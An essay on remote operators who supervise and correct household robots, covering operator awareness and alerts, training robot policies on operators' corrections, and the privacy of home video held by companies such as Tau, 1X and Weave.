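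A heavy workload seems to lower awareness too. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people ran inspections with unmanned vehicles, and their awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose. If a company gives each operator more robots to relieve boredom, operators may therefore miss hazards because they have too much to do instead.

### Which remedies are worth having

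St. John and Smallman report that instant replay, an obvious aid for an operator who has just been called, was worse than having no tool at all. People still had to spot the changes themselves, and they missed live events while watching the replay. Even if a household robot holds still during a replay, the operator could miss what a child does in the meantime.

A useful replay would also have to be long. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a monitoring system, left out of the team's final entry to a robotics contest, in which an AI model watched a simulated household robot for signs of trouble. A 10-second window was too short because failures such as repeatedly missing the same grasp took longer to develop, so the team extended it to 30 seconds. Watching 30 seconds of video at normal speed would take at least three times as long as one of Weave's corrections. It is better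 to let software review the recording and show the operator a clip only if she asks for it.

A short written summary is more promising. St. John and Smallman developed a tool that automatically detects changes and lists them beside the main display, where the user can sort them by importance. People took 29 percent longer to find critical changes with circles drawn on the display itself than with the list.

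In the dishwasher example, a summary might read: "Fork stuck, three attempts. Right gripper holding fork. Child last seen behind island 6 seconds ago." It should also describe in words what the policy could not determine, such as which of two drawers is for cutlery, because a failure score alone doesn't show the operator what to check.

The operator should see this summary as soon as she connects. Later messages can stay at the edge of the screen if they aren't urgent, but urgent ones need a sound or a vibration. Liang and colleagues found that people absorbed in the camera picture overlooked pop-up messages about the software starting to help, which led to minor conflicts over control. The summary will also leave out anything the software failed to detect, such as a child, so the operator still has to look around the room before she moves anything.

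A map of people and fragile objects could help most with foreseeing, because it can keep a person on display after the camera has lost them. It must also display how old the information is. If the child was last seen t seconds ago and walks at speed v, the child may be anywhere within

r = v × t

A person moving at half a metre a second could be 2 metres from their last known position after four seconds and 5 metres away after ten. A fixed dot at that position would give the operator false reassurance. A growing circle would show where the person could be, and the robot could slow down automatically when the circle reaches its arm. The map should go beside the video rather than on top of it, to avoid clutter. This design is untested in homes, but it needs little beyond the person detection that a robot working around people should have anyway.

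Limits on shift length are easy to introduce, but these experiments don't support any particular number of minutes. A company could find its own limit by staging the doll test at different points in a shift and seeing when operators start to react more slowly. Alternating between watching and steering would probably also help.

Keeping one operator with one home for the whole visit, as Tau does, avoids the jumps. If the same operator came back each week, she would also learn about the vase and the back door. This requires one operator per robot and, with a good policy, leaves her watching passively for long stretches. Giving her real decisions, such as which room to do next, should keep her more alert than asking her to confirm that all is well. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored such intermediate divisions of work for this reason.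 A small group of regular homes with shared notes is a reasonable compromise for laundry and other low-risk chores, but one operator per home is worth the wages for chores near children.

### Muted microphones and blurred people

A household may not want a stranger to see or hear some of what would help the operator. Tau's robot films with cameras on its head and wrists, and the operator can talk through its speaker. But the company says that the microphones stay off, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage*. An adult must be at home throughout and can stop the visit at any point. With the microphones off, though, the operator can't hear that adult shout a warning from the next room, nor can she hear crying, breaking glass or a smoke alarm.

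There is still a good case for muting the audio. A company can keep a camera out of the bedroom, but a microphone in the kitchen may pick up a phone call about a medical test through the bedroom wall. It also records guests who never agreed to be recorded. During vacuuming, the operator might hear little of use, and the adult at home can deal with some of the dangers the operator can't hear.

As a compromise, the robot could process sound only on board. It could listen for an alarm, a cry, breaking glass or the word "stop", halt by itself, and send the operator a one-line alert without any audio. A television would occasionally trigger it, and customers would have to trust that a live microphone isn't transmitting. If Tau prefers to keep the microphones off, it should give the adult a direct way to halt the robot, for example a button that works without the operator.

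Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, has said that the company's NEO robot can be kept out of parts of the home and might be able to blur people in the operator's view, according to Road to VR. He describes privacy as a sliding scale on which customers who share more data get a more useful robot. The argument for blurring is that an operator doesn't need to recognise anyone to fold towels, and seeing a person as a blurred shape is usually enough to keep the robot's arm away from them.

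The risk depends on how much the blur covers. If it covers faces, the operator can't tell whether someone has noticed the robot or is in pain. If it covers whole bodies, it may also hide a hand reaching under the gripper, or make a toddler indistinguishable from the parent standing behind. The Gadgeteer reports that Tau doesn't blur faces, so its operator may see that someone is frightened without hearing why.

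Blurring only the face and drawing a bright outline around the body would avoid most of this conflict. The outline might make a small child easier to notice than in ordinary video. Companies can blur recordings more heavily than the live picture, because nobody has to use a recording to avoid a collision. A company can use the freeze test to check whether blurring reduces safety, by asking operators where the child is and what the child is reaching for, with and without the blur. If they answer equally well both ways, the company has no safety reason to show them faces.

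## Training the policy on the operator's corrections

When an operator frees a fork from the cutlery basket, she finishes the chore and leaves a recording of how to do it. The company can train the policy on that recording so that the robot needs less help next time. If this works, each operator can look after more robots. But using her corrections for training gives her two jobs, protecting the home and producing data, and they sometimes conflict.

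### Why small errors compound

Imitation learning is the name for training a policy on recordings of people steering the robot. In its plainest form, behaviour cloning, each recorded moment pairs an observation o with the person's command a, and training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make those commands as probable as possible:

maximise Σ log π_θ(a | o)

The recordings mostly show situations that a competent person gets into. If the policy puts a plate in the cupboard two centimetres too far to the left, the next plate touches it. That hardly ever happened in the recordings, so the policy's next movement is less reliable and may push the stack towards the edge.

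Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classical analysis. Let e be the chance that the policy departs from the expert's choice at any one step, measured in situations from the expert's own runs. If a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, plain imitation adds at most

e × T²

to the expert's cost. The policy has T chances to go wrong, and after each mistake it may keep going wrong for up to T steps. If an expert instead labels the situations that the policy itself reaches, and the policy's error rate there is e, the extra cost is at most roughly

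u × e × T

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. With e = 0.001, T = 500 and u = 1, the two limits are 250 and 0.5.

These figures are upper bounds. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which mistakes do grow quadratically, but even there the exact formula gives about 92 mistakes for these numbers. A policy that often recovers by itself will make far fewer. The 0.5 is also optimistic for a kitchen. It assumes that the policy is as accurate among badly stacked plates as among well stacked ones, and that an expert could easily correct any mistake. She can move a misplaced plate, but she can't restore a broken wine glass. If u is as large as T, the advantage disappears.

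*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation can have a worst-case error bound that grows only in proportion to T. This assumes that the network can represent the expert's behaviour and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. People vary, and with a varying expert, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. The paper also shows that, without further assumptions, asking the expert what to do in situations the policy reaches doesn't improve the worst case, although Foster and colleagues expect it to help in practice.

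Robot movements are continuous, which can make a learned policy's errors worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert and the policy are both simple. Sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent this, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds action chunks as a second remedy. This theory explains why corrections might help a household robot, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

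### From an intervention to a new version

In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' method, the current policy acts, an expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the policy is retrained on her answers and all the earlier data. They tested it on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. Giving these corrections on a real machine is awkward for a human expert, because the machine may not carry out her commands and she can't feel whether they are any good.

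*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the expert decide when to take over. The expert then has sole control until she hands it back, and the system collects training data only during that time. In simulated driving between parked cars, the policy learned faster and more steadily than DAgger's, judged by collisions and departures from the road. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise danger and react to it. A remote operator who sees a delayed picture sometimes can't do this.

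Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, extended this approach to robot arms at work. Their system, Sirius, also uses the moments before the takeover. With a company's testing and release steps added, the fork's route into a new policy version might look like this:

1. The log marks when the operator took control and when she gave it back.
2. Software marks the last moments before the takeover as a warning. Liu and colleagues' operator took about 2 seconds to react, or 15 robot actions, so they exclude those 15 actions from training.
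3. Software gives the correction more weight than routine work.
4. Engineers retrain the policy on old and new data together.
5. They compare the new version with the old one, including on chores the old one did well.
6. The company sends the new version to a few robots and keeps the old one ready in case it has to switch back.

The weighting in step 3 follows a simple rule:

weight = share wanted in training / share in the recordings

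Liu and colleagues propose that interventions make up half of the training data. Demonstrations keep their recorded share, and data from the robot acting on its own makes up the rest. The recorded shares in the table are invented, and the other two columns are calculated from them using this rule.

| Kind of data | Share recorded | Share wanted | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
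| Robot working alone | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Interventions | 6% | 50% | 8.3 |
| Moments before interventions | 4% | 0% | 0 |

This method weights a second of correction about 19 times as heavily as a second of the robot's routine work. In simulation, Liu and colleagues compared giving corrections half the total training weight with giving them other shares, and half worked best. They suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections and a larger one leaves too little variety in the training data.

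Sirius was tested on two simulated assembly tasks and on a real arm that inserted gears and packed coffee pods. After three rounds, its reported success rates were 8 percent higher in simulation and 27 percent higher on the real arm than those of the best earlier methods. Only one operator supervised each task, so the warning period might need to change for an operator who reacts differently.

### Results since 2025

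Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6 learns from corrections and also from the robot's own successes and failures. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, train a second network, called a value function, to estimate how many steps remain until the task succeeds. They then judge a stretch of N steps by its advantage:

advantage = steps remaining before − N − steps remaining after

Suppose a robot folding a shirt is expected to need 120 more steps. If it is expected to need 60 more after the next 50, the advantage is 120 − 50 − 60 = 10, which means the robot is slightly ahead of expectation. If the shirt slips during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 150, the advantage is −80. Both stretches stay in the training data, labelled positive or negative according to a threshold for the task. When the robot is later put to work, the policy is instructed to produce the positive kind of behaviour.

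| Task and time limit | Data collected on the robot | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | 300 runs a round, no corrections | Over 90% success, 50% more items an hour after two rounds |
| One T-shirt, collar must face up, 200 s | 600 runs a round, no corrections | 97% success after two rounds |
| Cardboard boxes, 600 s | 600 runs alone and 360 with corrections a round | About 90% success at folding and labelling, twice the output after two rounds |
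| Double espresso, 200 s | Runs alone and corrections | Over 90% success, more than twice the output |
| Button-up shirts, 500 s | Runs alone and corrections | Under 90% success, but more than twice the output and about half the failures |

The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These are strong results for chores that last several minutes. They are weaker evidence of what the corrections contributed, because both T-shirt tasks improved without corrections and the other tasks combined corrections with independent runs.

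Amin and colleagues consider corrections useful mainly for fixing large mistakes and showing solutions that the policy wouldn't find alone. An intervention disrupts the task, its quality varies, and it does little to improve speed. Even so, they label every correction as positive, which they call reasonable if experts always correct well.

*ROVE* (2026), a study from the robot maker XPENG and three universities, shows what can happen when that assumption fails. A humanoid robot erased a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. When a supervisor expected a failure, she paused the policy, and a second person in a headset and motion-capture equipment matched the robot's pose before taking over. Even skilled operators then hesitated or pulled the hand back while adjusting to the robot's position. A policy trained to copy these interventions, as in HG-DAgger, did worse on both tasks than one trained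 only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated too.

To fix this, the researchers separated this period of adaptation from the recovery that followed. Their value function treats everything up to the end of the adaptation as leading to failure, and the policy learns to favour actions that made real progress. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45.0 to 80.0 percent on the whiteboard task and from 56.7 to 86.7 percent on the toaster task.

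When Li and colleagues used their smoother takeover to collect corrections, the resulting policies did 19 percent better on average than policies trained on an equal duration of ordinary teleoperation. The two studies used different robots and comparisons, but together they suggest that a company should fix its takeover before it trains on the corrections that follow.

A correction can also be good in one respect and arbitrary in another. Operators pushing a plug into a socket may all line it up the same way but approach from different heights. *BEE* (2026) describes a network that predicts both the human correction and how consistent corrections will be in each dimension of movement. The policy must stay close to the human correction in dimensions where corrections agree, but has more freedom where they vary.

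Other projects give the operator less to do. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, people label outcomes and reset the scene but supply no corrective movements. *ESI* (2026) replaces the human teacher with an AI model that makes task decisions and corrects the policy. It also describes an earlier system, Yell At Your Robot, that used corrections in ordinary language to improve a robot's choice of steps. That method would suit an operator who advises rather than steers. Robots in homes would still need supervision under all these approaches, because a failed practice run may leave broken glass on the floor and no technician is present to reset the room.

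### When supervision and data collection conflict

An operator concerned only with safety steps in as soon as she is worried. If her employer also judges her by the data she produces, she has a reason to let the robot continue a little longer, because the policy may learn more from a recovery that starts close to failure. In *ROVE*, interventions typically start close to failure. That is acceptable for a whiteboard task in a laboratory, but not in a home when waiting that long could break a wine glass.

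Waiting can also spoil the data. Suppose an operator watches a mistake develop for 6 seconds before she acts. At Liu and colleagues' rate, the robot takes 45 actions in that time, but only the last 15 fall in the excluded period. The other 30 enter the training data as ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues' system uses the policy's uncertainty at recent takeovers to set the level of uncertainty that counts as risky, so an operator who habitually takes over late would probably raise that level.

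Someone with no stake in how much data the operators produce should review a sample of recordings and measure the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the operator's takeover. The company also needs a short list of situations in which the operator must act at once, such as when a child is within reach of the arm. It should never pay operators by the number or type of corrections they make.

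Paying operators per correction would encourage the opposite fault, stepping in too early. Training then gives good robot behaviour a weight of zero, and the correction may add nothing, as with many corrections in *Q-OIL*. A reviewer can watch clips that end just before the takeover and decide whether she would have intervened. In doubtful cases, staff can recreate the scene in a mock-up home and let the policy continue. Early interventions waste some labour and data, but late ones can lead to injury, so a company that can't get the timing exactly right should err towards intervening early.

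Operators also make mistakes, and weighting their corrections heavily teaches those mistakes to the policy. An operator in a hurry might slide a pan across a lit hob instead of lifting it, and the policy may learn to do the same. A value function can flag corrections that set the task back, but it would score this one highly because sliding is quick. People therefore need to review corrections made near heat, blades or bystanders, along with a random sample of the rest. Comparing how several operators handle the same problem would show which habits belong to one person.

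Frequent easy recoveries can outweigh rare dangerous ones in training. For example, an operator might make 1,000 interventions of equal length, 990 to straighten a sleeve and 10 to move a hot pan. If interventions make up half of the training weight, the sleeve interventions get 49.5 percent of the total and the pan interventions get 0.5 percent.

Discarding the runs with the fewest interventions to save storage could make this worse. Liu and colleagues did this in simulation, keeping only 500 runs per task, and lost no performance, even though one task had more than 3,000 runs. In a home, the same rule would keep a visit in which the operator corrected six crooked sleeves and discard one in which the operator intervened once to prevent a burn. A company should sort interventions by the harm they prevented, reserve part of the training data for the serious ones, and report success separately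 for each group. Staff can add examples of the rarest dangers by staging them safely, such as with a cold pan and a doll.

An update may also remove a behaviour the operator relied on. Suppose the robot has always paused for a second before opening a cupboard, and she uses the pause to look for the child. Amin and colleagues' training penalises every extra step, so it would tend to remove a pause that adds nothing to the task. The new version would be faster but harder for her to supervise.

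Not every round of training helps. In the box task, output fell before it rose. Amin and colleagues restart from the original pretrained model each time so that errors don't build up across versions, but this doesn't ensure that the new version behaves like the last one. Before a release, the company should ask operators which cues they use, test whether those cues still work, and let the operators practise with the new version outside customers' homes. It also has to recalibrate any failure detector that reads the policy's internal signals, because retraining changes them.

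### Customers' homes and the alternatives

Running a policy in real kitchens is the best way to find out where it fails in them. Tau records every visit, including video, depth, the robot's own sensor readings and each of the operator's commands, and trains on the data, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. The drawback is that the recordings also show private rooms and people who may not have agreed to be recorded.

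In a staged home, staff can let a policy run and correct it without any customer on camera. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* reported in June 2026 that Encord, a San Francisco startup that sells training data, had furnished a living room, kitchen and bathroom in a building in Hayward. One worker there scatters batteries, pens and scissors over a desk, then steers robot arms to put them away. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for data. However, someone has to make up the mess in a staged home, and one home can't supply the variety of hundreds of households.

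Wearable devices record people doing chores with their own hands. Phones strapped to the forehead capture what a person did but not the exact force and grip. TechSpot reports that Sunday Robotics uses $400 gloves that mirror its robot's hands and measure grip strength and finger placement during real household chores. Ken Goldberg doubts that home robots are ready but considers this kind of data an innovative step.

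Recordings from gloves and headsets don't show what the policy would have done wrong, so they can't replace corrections, but they can help in judging progress. In *ROVE*, adding videos of people made the value function better at recognising a half-erased whiteboard as unfinished. Wearable devices can also film the wearer's family and possessions, which shifts the loss of privacy to another household unless the work takes place in a studio.

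Training in simulation doesn't intrude on anyone, and a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without hurting anyone. PYMNTS argues that simulation can't replace real data because simulators still model the physics of grasping poorly. That is a good reason not to rely on simulation for handling wet cutlery or soft clothing, but a weaker objection to using it to practise emergency stops.

| Source | Main gap in realism | Whom it exposes |
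| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers' homes | Few examples of rare dangers | Customers and bystanders |
| Staged homes | Little of the variety of real households | Staff |
| Phones and smart glasses | No direct measure of force, no robot mistakes | Wearers and people near them |
| Sensor gloves | No robot mistakes | Wearers and people near them |
| Simulation | Inaccurate physics of grasping | Nobody |

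Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, estimates that robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world data from specialist collectors, PYMNTS reports. His company sells such data, but a market even close to that size would show that customers' homes aren't the only source.

The company could sensibly train the policy on basic skills and dangerous situations elsewhere, and use customers' homes mainly to find the failures that remain. It could then keep only short clips. If a robot needs help 6 times an hour, keeping each 10-second correction and the 30 seconds before it means storing 4 minutes of every hour. But methods like π∗0.6 also learn from complete runs, including successful ones, so a company that keeps only clips loses part of that benefit.

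### What operators describe

Fernando Flores, a senior robotic pilot at Encord, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He told the Miami Herald that he checks for spills, empties the mug back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. He said the repetition can cause some discomfort but becomes second nature. He varies the data by moving the mug and changing the objects around the coffee maker. He rejects the idea that the job is easy or dumb and says it involves critical thinking.

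Flores deletes the recording of an attempt when he spills coffee. He explained that more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds don't make good data. Deleting such recordings is reasonable when they are demonstrations for a policy to copy. A home service should keep them, because some failure detectors train on failed runs and an investigator may need to see what happened. Its operators should be able to exclude a recording from training but not erase it.

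Some operators also judge their own work. *Humanoid Robot Teleoperator*, an advertisement for a job in Santa Clara, lists the duties as steering robots through daily tasks, checking the footage for quality, labelling the actions in it and making small repairs. Operators can label their own recordings efficiently because they remember what they were trying to do, but they may overlook their own mistakes, so a second person should check a sample of their work.

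The work of training robots is spreading to places with lower wages. *AI robots' 'physical' education* (Christopher, 2025) describes Naveen Kumar, who folds hand towels in southern India as part of a growing workforce that teaches robots how people move. The Miami Herald reports that Tutor Intelligence, a Massachusetts company, has people in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston controlling robot arms at its 100-robot training site. It also reports that Gatsby used a teleoperator in Mexico to clean an American home, which contradicts the company's claim that it needs no live operator.

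Flores and Kumar produce training data away from customers, so their accounts contain little about supervising a robot around a family. Encord plans to combine data production with supervision. Its cofounder Ulrik Hansen expects hundreds of operators to learn where robots fail and step in when needed, after which the company can move the work abroad or to the Midwest. The people who then take over will not have seen those failures develop. Retraining may build some of the first operators' experience into the policy, but the new operators will also need written notes, recorded examples and practice on the failures that remain.

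## Protecting the people in the home

Suppose a robot is wiping a kitchen counter where the customer has left a letter from a clinic. The remote operator can read the letter while steering the robot, and anyone who opens the recording later can read it too. If the company trains on the recording, the letter also very slightly affects the learned policy. The live view, the stored recording and the trained model therefore expose the customer in different ways, and deleting the video only removes the exposure from the stored recording.

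### How long each exposure lasts

The robot's live view normally reaches only one remote operator and ends with the session. But if the view shows a private letter, the operator may remember what she read, and nobody can undo that. The best protection is for the customer to put the letter away beforehand, or for software to hide it before the picture leaves the robot.

A stored recording can reach many more people. A weekly one-hour visit by a robot with three cameras produces 156 hours of video a year, and the risk of a leak grows the longer the company keeps it. If q is the chance that a recording leaks in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that it leaks within n years is

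1 − (1 − q)^n

With an invented q of 2 percent, the risk is 18 percent over ten years and less than 0.2 percent over 30 days. Deletion ends the risk from the company's own copy but doesn't recover copies that others have made.

The footage's influence on a trained model is the hardest to remove. Training on footage from every visit adjusts the same set of numbers, so no separate part of the model stores what it learned from one kitchen. The sure remedy is to train again without the footage. Amin and colleagues already restart from the same pretrained model in every round, and a company that did the same could leave out whatever customers had asked it to delete since the last round. Any home footage used to train the pretrained model would still affect the result.

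How much this matters depends on what the model produces. A policy that outputs only arm movements is unlikely to reveal the contents of a letter. A model that generates video, such as the one 1X uses to derive movements, deserves more caution because image generators sometimes reproduce their training images almost exactly.

### What the companies promise

Tau is the most explicit about the data it collects. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* quotes the company's website, which states that recording is not optional, that the models learn from the unedited footage, and that "there is no separate, sanitized copy." One trained operator sees the live feed. Supervisors and support staff can see footage after a complaint or a safety problem, and Tau's engineers and its storage and processing contractors can also access the data.

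The live feed goes only to an operator station in Tau's building, but people with access can view stored video remotely, according to The Gadgeteer. The vendor that labels the footage can view it but not download it. The Russian security site SecurityLab (*Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире*, 2026) reports that Tau encrypts the recordings and stores them in Google's cloud, and that the company acknowledges its security is still developing.

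Tau keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. Its licence to use the footage is perpetual and continues after the customer closes their account, so someone who leaves the service needs to request deletion separately. It is best to make the request on the day of the visit, because Tau promises not to use deleted footage again but can't remove its effect on a model it has already trained. Tau also keeps written records of what the robot cleaned, how long it took and what went wrong for seven years, so some information about a visit may remain after the video is deleted.

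In return, Tau promises not to sell personal information, run facial recognition or match faces between visits. Euronews adds that Tau won't use the footage for behavioural advertising. These are meaningful limits on what Tau does with the footage, but customers still can't have the cleaning without the recording.

1X has promised customers more choice. Its operators are based in the United States and can't take control of NEO without the owner's approval, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). Rings around the robot's ears change colour while an operator is active. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes a company FAQ saying that 1X doesn't sell the data or build profiles from it, and that customers can opt out of helping to improve the robot.

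The opt-out is hard to reconcile with what Børnich, the chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal. He called data sharing a "social contract" that buyers accept, because 1X can't improve the product without their data. Both could be true if most customers share their data and a few opt out, but a buyer needs to know whether opting out also stops 1X from storing the video. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 27 October, doesn't answer this, because it covers the company's website, orders and job applications and doesn't mention robot cameras. A buyer should get the terms for the robot itself in writing before paying $20,000.

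According to New Atlas, Weave's operators see only the camera images and diagnostic information, and the company collects no audio. This published assurance covers the live view but not how long Weave keeps the video. The FAQ for Weave's newer robot, Isaac 1, describes the robot as autonomous by default for its laundry and tidying routines, with teleoperation when needed to finish the job. Reece (2026), a software developer who quoted the FAQ, objected that a home robot isn't ready until it can work alone and keep its data in the home.

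| Robot or service | Live view | Stored video | Use for training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tau | One operator for the whole visit | Kept until the customer requests deletion | Compulsory |
| 1X NEO | An operator, after the owner approves | Outside the scope of the October 2025 policy | Customer can opt out |
| Weave Isaac 0 | An operator during corrections | Not covered by the assurance on operators | Not covered by the assurance on operators |
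| Gatsby | Not fully disclosed | Not fully disclosed | Not fully disclosed |
| Matic vacuum | Support staff, if the owner authorises it | None, except for authorised support | No video collected for it |

The Gatsby row follows Geekspin, which reports that the company hasn't fully explained what a remote operator can see or what it stores. The last row shows that a home robot doesn't have to send out video. Matic Robots' *Privacy Policy* states that the company's vacuum does all its processing on board. A vacuum has a far simpler job than a humanoid, so Matic can do without remote operators and a large store of household video. As learned policies improve, other companies should be able to rely less on both for at least some chores.

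### Two exposures through robot vacuums

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers hired to label images from iRobot's test vacuums for AI training had posted some of them on social media, including one of a woman on a toilet. Reviewed's *Is my robot vac spying on me?* recounts that iRobot had sent video from product testers' homes to contractors outside the United States. The company maintained that its agreement with the testers covered this, but some testers felt they had never agreed to it.

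The workers had legitimate access to the pictures, so encryption would not have stopped them, and neither would background checks on the company's own staff. Any service that sends raw household video to a labelling vendor has the same weakness. A company can reduce the risk by removing faces and documents first and sending only the seconds that need a label.

In the other case, Fortune reported in early 2026 that a man had accidentally gained access to thousands of live robot vacuums. Robots in thousands of homes depend on the same company's servers, so one fault there can expose all of them. It is also worrying that he did it by accident, because someone trying to get in might have found the same fault and kept quiet.

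A similar fault in a humanoid service would be worse. A vacuum's camera sits a few centimetres above the floor, while NEO is 5 feet 6 inches tall and can see a letter on the counter. If the fault also allowed control, a stranger could move the robot's arms. Tau's arrangement reduces these risks because its staff take the robot away after each visit, whereas NEO and Isaac 0 stay in the owner's home day and night.

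### The controls and their weak points

Keeping the robot out of certain rooms is the simplest control. Tau's robots don't enter bedrooms or bathrooms unless customers opt in when booking, and they can also exclude other rooms, areas or objects. Tau gives these instructions to the operator, who has to remember and follow them. A boundary in the robot's software is stronger because it works even if the operator forgets. With either control, the camera can still see through an open door, so the customer has to close the door unless the software also blacks out that part of the picture.

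Requiring the customer's approval for each remote session, as 1X promises, lets the customer put away private papers before an operator sees them. This works well for a scheduled chore but badly for short corrections, because a robot that needs help six times an hour would ask for permission each time, and most people would soon approve without thinking. A better rule for such robots might be permission for one room and one chore, which expires when the chore ends. Customers should also check that the approval requirement covers watching as well as steering, because an operator who can watch without taking control may not otherwise need permission.

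A camera shutter protects the home between chores. If the customer closes it by hand and can see that it is shut, she doesn't have to trust the company's software. It can't be used during a chore, because the robot needs to see. A light that shows when an operator is active goes out when the policy takes over again, although the cameras may still be recording for training. A separate recording light would fix this.

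Background checks can exclude applicants with a record of theft or stalking, but they can't identify someone who will misuse access for the first time. Random reviews of what operators looked at would help deter misuse. View-only access, which Tau gives its labelling vendor, stops people from copying files in bulk, but they can still photograph the screen.

Deletion also needs a precise definition. Schneier's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* reports that the vacuum maker Ecovacs reserved the right to keep and use recordings that customers had deleted in its app. Customers who press "delete" would reasonably expect the company to do neither. A good deletion notice would list the company's copies, its contractors' copies and the next training run, with a date for each.

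Short retention is the strongest of these controls because deleted video cannot be exposed, even by dangers that nobody foresaw. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer who formerly led the New York attorney general's internet bureau, told TechRadar that subpoenas, search warrants and intruders could all expose data that a customer considers private. Data could also pass to a new owner, since 1X's website policy allows it to transfer personal information in a merger or bankruptcy. A promise not to sell data may not cover the sale of the whole company.

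### Hiding details from the operator

Blurring people can make it harder for the operator to keep them safe, but much of what is private in a home is objects. In *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015) studied how much detail software could remove from objects before the operator's work suffered.

The researchers began by asking 50 people what would worry them about a teleoperated robot at home. Without being prompted about privacy, 44 percent mentioned it, while 36 percent mentioned harm to people or property. Respondents worried more about bedrooms and bathrooms than about kitchens, and more about bank statements than about jewellery. Because the private information on the most sensitive items is mostly text, the researchers looked for filters that make text unreadable.

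A second survey showed 47 people pictures of nine objects, including a credit card, a pregnancy test and a pair of trousers, under four filters:

- an ordinary blur
- a line drawing made from the edges in the picture
- "superpixels", which replace each patch of similar pixels with its average colour
- superpixels with the colours shifted as well, so that a familiar brand is harder to recognise

For every object, people were significantly more comfortable with the colour-shifted superpixels than with the blur or the line drawing. One respondent said that a superpixel filter let the robot identify an object as a credit card but revealed nothing else about it. When asked whether they would show operators clearer pictures to get better work, 59 percent agreed with conditions, such as keeping certain objects hidden. Another 19 percent agreed unconditionally, and 16 percent refused.

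The researchers then had 18 people steer a two-armed robot that was hidden behind a barrier. Participants had four minutes to put three objects from a table into a box. Each person used three views in varying order. The clean view showed everything, the obscured view combined the colour-shifted filter with a colourless 3D picture of the objects on the table, and the box view replaced each object with a plain box. After the task, participants took a quiz on what they had seen, such as whether the table held medication or political literature. They then got control of the robot again, this time just to snoop.

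| | Obscured view compared with clean view |
| --- | --- |
| Objects placed in the box | No significant difference (p = 0.72) |
| Ease of use, participants' rating | 0.67 points worse |
| Privacy while snooping, participants' rating | 2.06 points better |
| Quiz answers while snooping | Significantly less accurate (p < 0.001) |

Snoopers pushed objects around to read their labels and brought them close to the camera. This doubled their quiz scores with the clean view but brought no significant gain with the two filtered views. Participants found the box view hard to use at first but improved markedly with practice, which suggests that professional operators could get used to stronger filters than beginners can handle.

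These results make a good case for filtering text out of the live view, at least for moving objects, but they don't show that filtering is harmless. The study tested only one task, and with 18 people it could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance. Butler and colleagues also didn't measure how often a filter led to accidental damage. An operator who has to tell a wool label from a cotton one, or a clean plate from a dirty one, needs some of the detail their filter removes. She could ask for a clear picture of that item, and the system could log the request.

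The filter also protects residents' privacy only from the operator. If the company stores the original video for training, the clinic's letter is still in the archive. The company could train on filtered video instead, but the policy would then probably have to work from filtered video too, and might perform worse.

Surveys are a weak guide to what people will accept at home. Butler and colleagues found that people worried more about some objects when they saw a picture than when they only read the name, and they recommend asking customers about images of their own homes. People can also want a robot while disliking its data collection. In a 2025 poll of TechRadar's WhatsApp followers, 47 percent of 870 respondents were unsure about a robot learning from data in their home but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, while 39 percent called it awful and a breach of privacy. Only 6 percent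 were happy to let it train there. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures don't represent the public.

### Guests, children and domestic workers

A customer can decide whether cheap cleaning is worth a recording of her kitchen, but a guest who arrives partway through gets no such choice and may not realise that anyone is watching. Erin Relford, a privacy engineer at Google, argues in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that people near a robot may not know whether software or a remote person controls it, or which company is behind it. She recommends notices at entrances and lights or sounds that show when cameras and microphones are active.

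A warning in the invitation is better than a notice at the front door, because a guest who reads the notice on the doorstep has to choose between being filmed and going home. With a one-hour appointment such as Tau's, the household can usually avoid the problem by not inviting anyone during that hour. If the robot stays in the home, the easiest courtesy is to switch it off while guests are there. The robot could also stop and ask the customer whenever it detects an unfamiliar person, if it can do so without storing a face.

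Parents decide whether the children who live in the home can be recorded, and a recording made when a child is three may still exist when that child is thirty. A parent can't make this decision for a visiting friend's child. Companies could reduce both problems by automatically excluding footage that shows a child from the training data. Detection errors would let some of this footage through. The policy would also learn less about working near children, so companies would need staged scenes to make up for it.

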